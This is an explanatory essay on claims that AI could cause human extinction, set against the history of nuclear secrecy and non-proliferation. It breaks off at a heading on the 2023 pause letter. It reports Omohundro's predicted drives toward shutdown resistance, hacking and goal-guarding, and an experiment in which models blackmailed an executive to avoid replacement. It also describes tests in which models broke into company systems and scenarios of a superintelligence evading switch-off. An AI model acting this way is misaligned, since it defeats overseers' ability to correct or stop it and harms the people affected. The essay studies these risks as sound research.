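# Warnings that AI could cause human extinction, the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the dispute over confining development to a few

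## The terms of the dispute and the atomic history behind it

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival, and who should be allowed to build it if it does, became public in 2023, when many AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies warned that the technology might kill or disempower humanity. They compared the danger to nuclear war. Some people who shared the worry proposed that only a few supervised developers, or a single one, should build the most powerful systems. Researchers who study the harms AI does today, developers who publish their models for anyone to use, and a number of academics replied that this framing excluded them and gave power to the companies giving the warning.

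The case for restriction combines three claims: AI could cause a catastrophe, it resembles nuclear weapons, and therefore few should build it. A person can accept any of these and reject the next. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count catastrophic risk among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons but give more weight to the differences. They would rather governments agree on how to behave with AI than try to restrict its development. Even people who accept the resemblance can disagree about what to do, as officials and scientists did about nuclear weapons in 1946. Months after Hiroshima, some argued for placing dangerous nuclear work under one international body, some for banning the weapons outright, and some for keeping the largest arsenal in American hands. The third claim also does not depend on the first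 two, since a government might confine AI to a few firms purely for commercial or military advantage.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world, including harm that most people would survive, so evidence for a catastrophic risk may be weak evidence for an existential one. Writers also distinguish two ways AI might cause either kind of harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and people cannot stop or correct them. Limiting the number of builders would leave terrorists fewer places to obtain a dangerous system, but loss of control could still occur if even one of the remaining builders were careless.

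An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly processes data and adjusts them until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large amounts of training compute require many advanced chips, so a government might be able to measure and limit it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Klyman and Piliero observe that very little can prevent a model from spreading once its parameters are published, and that users can cheaply train away its safeguards.

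Non-proliferation, the policy of preventing more actors from obtaining a dangerous technology, is a term from nuclear affairs. Many of the episodes that writers on AI cite, often in a single line, also come from nuclear history.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to restrict nuclear technology before it existed. In London in 1933 he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron striking an atomic nucleus could free two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply until it released energy on an industrial or explosive scale. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret*,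 a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart based on the participants' own papers, describes a cool reception. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he was after money because he patented his ideas.

In Germany in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later said they had disagreed about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume that one would happen and prepare for it.

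By mid-March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases about two neutrons for each nucleus that splits. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, wanted to suppress the result. Fermi did not, but he accepted the majority's wish, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the group's papers. A cable to Paris then set out a wider scheme. Physicists would still submit papers so that journals could certify who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

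Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to them to come from a couple of refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and an inaccurate American press release had led them to think the important news was already out. Their paper of 22 April estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and within about a week German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

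Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs. The result meant that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but the Columbia administrator George Pegram sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on the element later named plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. After two Berkeley physicists published a closely related finding that June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee of physicists was censoring the whole American field without government involvement.

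German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave it up, and then relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt this in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed it.

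### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller was working in a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on a possible hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. He noticed that any such explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth, which might cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea to fuse as well. If that reaction sustained itself, a single secret test in America or Germany could spread it across the planet.

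Some in the group did not take Teller seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking Nazi rule preferable to any chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The physicists immediately went back to their calculations. They concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible and had only seemed possible because Teller had used very conservative assumptions, and Teller came to agree. The first atomic test, in July 1945, confirmed their conclusion.

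Ord praises them for checking but is uneasy about how they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out the outside scrutiny that an ordinary academic paper receives, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the weapon. He suggests that the project could have assigned one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. To show that such people could err, he cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, expected that hydrogen bomb to yield five megatons because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form did, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

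Bravo is an imperfect parallel. The scientists there misjudged how strongly a fuel chosen for burning would burn. The question in 1942 was whether air would burn at all, and an error of the same proportion might not have changed the answer. Ord's complaint about procedure still holds, because the few people permitted to know about the danger were also building the bomb, and nobody else had a say in whether their assurance was good enough. In Germany, the politicians may not have received any assurance. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, remembered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never told him for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control.

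### Soviet spying and three verdicts on secrecy

The American programme, known in its last three years as the Manhattan Project, had its main laboratory in the New Mexico desert and kept its work secret even from most of the government, but Soviet intelligence penetrated it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's report on the feasibility of a bomb, at about the time American scientists first learned what the report contained. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a very detailed account of the plutonium weapon in October 1945. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in total. The Soviet Union was an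 ally at the time, and its recruiters seldom relied on money because they found that appeals to the good of the world worked better.

Ord reports the common estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Secrecy itself also gave Soviet scientists a clue in 1940, when they noticed that well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that an American project was under way.

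Three studies written with AI in mind have examined this record. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions. His 1934 patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Judged by the odds at the time, his later campaign probably slowed the German project, but the Germans fell so far behind for unrelated reasons that the delay may have made little difference.

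Ord is more sceptical, and guesses that spying will remain effective for those who choose to use it. He thinks even a group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough, which would leave the leader almost no extra time for safety work. Safety research therefore has to proceed alongside the technology. He concedes that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual advantages, especially a large network of foreign communists.

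*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives the harshest verdict on secrecy, focusing on the damage it did within the United States. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled what others could know and won arguments by pointing to their ignorance. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Several scientists thought it would take far less, but secrecy rules kept them from making the case, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. In January 1946, military planners listed 17 Soviet cities to attack and assumed 196 bombs for the purpose, but the United States had only around seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe do allow that secrecy can sometimes help, because it lets leaders make concessions that a hawkish public would punish.

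These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different effects of secrecy: how much it delayed a rival with few spies, how much a rival with many spies still learned, and how well the state keeping the secret made decisions. None of the three studies found that secrecy kept the bomb from a determined rival for long.

### The plans of 1946

Some of the bomb's builders had wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union before the weapon was used. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed this to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Churchill dismissed it. After Hiroshima the idea became respectable. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, advised by a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,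 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented the board's plan.

The board believed that inspection alone would not be enough. If nations kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for. The board instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a monopoly on every activity that had military uses. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document came to be known, required the authority to own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. The authority would refine the ore, run the dangerous plants and do the research, including research on explosives. Any national plant of the same kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also distribute its facilities among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would end up with all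 of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Nations could still run power stations under licence, using fuel the authority had "denatured" by adding a form of uranium or plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and effort could remove the additive. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. The plan said the United States would hand over its facilities in phases once the authority existed, but was vague about what would happen to the bombs it already had. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

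President Truman gave the job of presenting an American proposal to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted and who declined to act as a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", in words that Williams (2005) quotes in a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment. His version differed from the consultants' plan in ways that mattered to Moscow:

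| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | The international authority does all of it | Private industry does it, under inspection or licence |
| Violations | Visible early, because only the authority may do dangerous work | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack |
| Security Council veto | Not the centre of the plan | Abolished for atomic matters |
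| First step | Phased transfer of American facilities once the authority exists | A survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the United States |

The issue in the last row did the most damage. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that Americans didn't know about its uranium or its scientific progress. Under the plan, he said, it would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The public dispute over the formal veto mattered less, since a state that broke the treaty would face the threat of war with or without a vote.

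Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse sequence. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own law. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

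*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, including one by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That explains why the Soviets rejected this plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer one would have succeeded. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country, while many American officials supported international control only on terms that required no concessions from them. Under any plan, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it regarded as mortal danger. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946.

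### Fissile material, inspectors and the treaty

The narrower system that followed could work because a bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction and is very hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile form, uranium-235. It is chemically identical to the rest, so a country has to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass, a process called enrichment. A country can instead make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Ord puts uranium separation at about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, compared with 4 per cent for the laboratory that designed the bombs.

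By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but they could not have controlled the supply for long because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolize. Enrichment and reprocessing were easier to control. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run ordinary power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed. But enrichment has become easier since 1945. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the gas centrifuge work after the war, and by Ord's figures it enriches uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods.

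The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded five years later. The LessWrong forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls the IAEA much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. The agency audits nuclear programs but owns no mines and holds no monopoly. A government declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each facility. Inspectors compare the accounts with operating records, count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aim to notice promptly if roughly a bomb's worth of material goes missing, which the agency defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

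Audits of declared sites cannot find undeclared ones, as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme showed in 1991. Since 1997 the agency has therefore offered states an additional protocol, under which they report more of their nuclear industry and inspectors may visit more places and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency cannot punish a state for a breach, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

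The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made those inspections a general duty for countries without the bomb. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology and is promised help in obtaining it, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and the five still have their weapons.

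Most of the world has accepted these terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Critics have long objected that the arrangement sorts countries into permanent ranks. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty's relative success to timing, because it became possible only after the two superpowers had grown vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the weapon from anyone else.

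## The argument that AI could end humanity, 1965 to 2022

By the time the NPT opened for signature, people already knew that nuclear weapons could kill millions. The claim that AI could end humanity has always depended more on argument, because the machines it concerns did not exist when people began to make it. Several writers contributed steps in the argument over about half a century, and at least one of them wanted such a machine built as soon as possible.

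### Loss of control

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the best-known account of how this might happen to I. J. Good in 1959. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably match a human baby for many times the cost, and the baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach that machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

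Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next generation. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He gave no reason why it might not be docile and did not establish how large each improvement would be.

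The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied part of the missing reason by separating intelligence from goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis, repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a system more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, as some philosophers think, Bostrom argues that a system could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty grasps those facts. The thesis doesn't address how likely a badly chosen goal is.

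The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that systems with very different goals would behave in similar ways. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. His example in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, was a robot built to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure, so it would act to prevent that. It would try to break into other computers because having more of them would let it play better. If its designers forbade it to rewrite its own code, it would treat the ban as another problem to solve.

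Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence and listed five intermediate goals that would help with almost any final one: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A modest goal does not obviously remove the danger, because a system told to make 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check again that it had made 32. Bostrom also added qualifications that later summaries often omit. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent, an agent that wants others to trust its promises may have reason to change its own goals, and an agent facing rivals of similar power may have more to lose than to gain from expanding.

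Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained why people would give such a system the wrong goal. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) states the difficulty mathematically. If the objective includes only *k* of the world's *n* variables, an optimizer will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values when that gains it anything on the *k*, and people may care a great deal about one of the variables left out. King Midas likewise got exactly what he asked for. On this account, the machine needs no consciousness or malice to cause harm, only great competence and an incomplete instruction. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer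 to them.

The loss-of-control argument combines these steps. People build a system far more capable than themselves, perhaps with the help of earlier systems, and give it an objective that omits something they value. When they try to correct it, the system has reason to resist, and it succeeds because it is more capable than they are.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replied that they don't need one, since a machine cannot achieve its objective if it is dead. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested that kind of reply with decision theory. His paper *Instrumental Divergence* points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would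 help most people achieve their ends, yet few try to become one, because it would take time and they might fail.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and represents them with a randomly chosen function that gives higher numbers to outcomes she likes more. Sia then chooses whichever of *n* actions has the best expected result. Gallow counts an action as favoured by rationality alone if the chance that she chooses it is greater than 1/*n*. This is true of actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later. It is not true in general of survival, self-improvement, or acquiring technology and resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

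Gallow concludes that convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. This seriously weakens confident versions of the argument, but the result assumes that desires are drawn at random, whereas engineers train AI systems for particular tasks. Gallow acknowledges that training might make their aims safer than random ones. It might instead favour long, ambitious projects in which resources are nearly always useful, and only evidence about actual systems can settle which effect it has.

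### Misuse

The argument from misuse needs almost none of this, because a person supplies the aim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes misuse as a separate route to extinction, alongside accidents. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes expert knowledge that few people have. If AI provides that knowledge, more people can make one, and a few of them may want to kill on a vast scale. Cheaper gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, adds to the danger.

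Warnings about AI misuse cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. These were only designs, and someone would still have had to make and disperse the substances. Chemical agents also do not spread from person to person, so an argument for extinction through misuse has to rely mainly on engineered diseases. Such a disease would have to reach almost everyone, with no government managing to contain it. The evidence that misuse is a catastrophic risk is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it is an existential one.

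### Carlsmith's estimate

In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report in which he tried to estimate the probability of humans losing control of AI. The report concentrates on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. They need not be superintelligent or good at everything.

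His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Uncertain pace of AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialized tools might do the work instead |
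| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove or expose the problem |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may prompt a response first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain and correct the failures |
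| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future run by AI might turn out to be good |

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5.1 per cent. Premises 3 and 5, which Carlsmith put at 40 per cent each, account for most of the reduction. Doubling either to 80 per cent doubles the result to about 10 per cent. Cutting premise 3 to 10 per cent lowers the result to 1.3 per cent. Making premise 6 certain raises it only from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent.

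Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers with great caution. When he used low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were worried. In May 2022 he raised the total, which has never covered misuse, to more than 10 per cent, in a note with no new figures for the separate premises.

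### Whether multiplying misleads

In an online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader objected that a 5 per cent chance of disaster implies 95 per cent confidence that none will happen, which seemed very high. Multiplying the probabilities of successive premises can produce such confidence almost by itself. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent will end up at no more than 53 per cent after six premises and 35 per cent after ten. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if scientists built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

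*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* makes a related complaint about the starting point. Carlsmith's premises list what must go wrong, as if the world were safe until then. The reviewer would rather ask what must go right for humanity to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) takes that approach. Its argument has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies the ways humanity might survive, each of which requires one premise to fail. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that this reverses the usual approach, since most writers assume that humanity continues and ask what could end it.

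But a short argument can mislead in the opposite direction. Carlsmith replied that it may hide how many separate things have to happen for its conclusion to be true. A reader who accepts "powerful AI would destroy humanity" in one step may never ask whether the first trillion dollars of damage would provoke a response. His report includes a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also comes to about 5 per cent. But he had adjusted his figures to agree with each other, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The long version is useful mainly for showing where two people disagree, though they can't determine by arithmetic which of their totals to trust.

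### What newer evidence bears on

Carlsmith wrote before anyone could observe AI agents at work on a large scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that in March 2025 a model could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time. By November 2026 it reported up to 27 hours on newer tasks. Companies now sell such agents and use them widely. This is strong evidence for premise 2 and for much of premise 1. Treating both as settled and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives about 10 per cent. But the figures for premises 3 and 4 should also change, because the same years produced evidence about how these systems behave.

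*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's middle premises into three claims that researchers can examine separately: some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, some will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and some of those will seek power. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers worked as email agents at an invented company and sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the experiment shows that the behaviour Omohundro predicted can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic judged that its models had been pursuing their assigned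 tasks recklessly, and did not find that they had tried to hide it.

These results make premise 3 harder to dismiss, because capable developers did not foresee what their own systems would do. They fall far short of the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. Premises 5 and 6 remain matters of judgement. Premise 5 depends on how governments and companies would act in a crisis nobody has lived through, and premise 6 depends partly on what makes a future valuable. Carlsmith allowed that sharing power with AI might one day be right, if people chose it deliberately.

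### Human frailty and the chance to intervene

Critics have mostly attacked the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, which makes their reasoning hard to examine. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three of their objections as premises and conclusions. One is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes now. The other two address the danger itself. The group is involved in the debate, since one member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

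According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance, malice or weak regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and society has good reasons to reduce them anyway. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as versatile as a person), superintelligence or AI takeover.

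Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better, but they reject the conclusion. Someone may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and they see no reason why society cannot both study these scenarios and address the failings. They also doubt the opening claim, because researchers working separately, none of them careless, might publish results that become dangerous in combination. A defender could call that a collective failing, but then every harm from any technology would count as human frailty, and the claim would no longer help anyone decide what to do. Finally, they object that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough or in time. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, both pioneers of modern AI, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong about it. Much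 of the frailty argument still holds as advice about misuse and accidents, but it is not a good reason to ignore loss of control.

Under the checkpoints argument, a hostile superintelligence is possible, but people would have many opportunities to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and so would want to preserve humanity. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which people would see coming, and people could also refuse to give it access to weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly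 through misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues divide these opportunities by whether they come before or after someone builds a superintelligence. They think it is too late afterwards, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack its way to weapons and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. Russell similarly compares saying "just switch it off" to saying that one can beat AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, by putting stones on the right squares. This reply is partly true by definition, since a superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly everything and would therefore foresee the attempt. It is much less persuasive for a system that is brilliant at programming but poor at deceiving people, and systems like that would probably come first.

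They see a better opportunity to act before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it depends on people recognizing that a system is about to become dangerous and agreeing to stop. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers still understand little of how their models work. Competition gives each company a reason to play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

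Carlsmith was more hopeful than this. He expected increasingly severe failures, some very harmful, that people would mostly contain, and he thought a frightening enough incident might lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans that seem impossible beforehand. After nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they otherwise might have, and people have so far held back from cloning humans. He thought correction could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, if safer systems cost more or performed worse, or if a system behaved well for years because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk. The disagreement over checkpoints is therefore largely about premises 4 and 5 of his own argument, and it depends more on the speed of AI progress than on any definition of superintelligence.

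### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

These arguments assume that people would recognize the catastrophe when it came. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction, from accumulative ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms. These harms weaken economic and political institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

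Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop the slow route and identify an earlier version of it in a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who described a future in which evolution gradually erodes humanity's potential or core values. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out their scenario as a sequence of events. Businesses adopt AI because it does many jobs well, people lose the work that made them economically useful, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to live. The scenario does not require a machine to resist being switched off, so neither Gallow's objection nor Pinker's applies.

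*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. A society with failing institutions might struggle to keep building data centres and chip factories. People would also have years to notice the decline, although they have noticed slow problems before and done little about them.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more limited claim that does not depend on future capabilities. They argue that AI could be an existential risk factor, Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For example, states that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less and take less care over safety, and the chance of a war between great powers may rise. AI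 would then increase the danger from nuclear weapons as well as being comparable to them.

Vredenburgh thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model needs to become more complicated to include accumulative risks, and the same is true of many proposals for avoiding catastrophe. Limiting who may build the most powerful systems might prevent a decisive event. It would do much less about accumulative risks, where the hazard is general ability that customers want to buy, because two or three closely supervised companies could displace as many workers as two hundred. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places most of the remedy later on, in how society adopts AI and whether people without work can still meet their needs.

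## The public warnings of 2023 and what AI researchers believe

Before 2023, mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists followed this argument. Between March and May of that year, two open letters and a resignation brought it to public attention and gave the impression that AI experts broadly agreed with it. The letters show that many prominent people were worried. Surveys are a better guide to what the rest of the field thought, although people often draw stronger conclusions from them than the data support.

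### The pause letter

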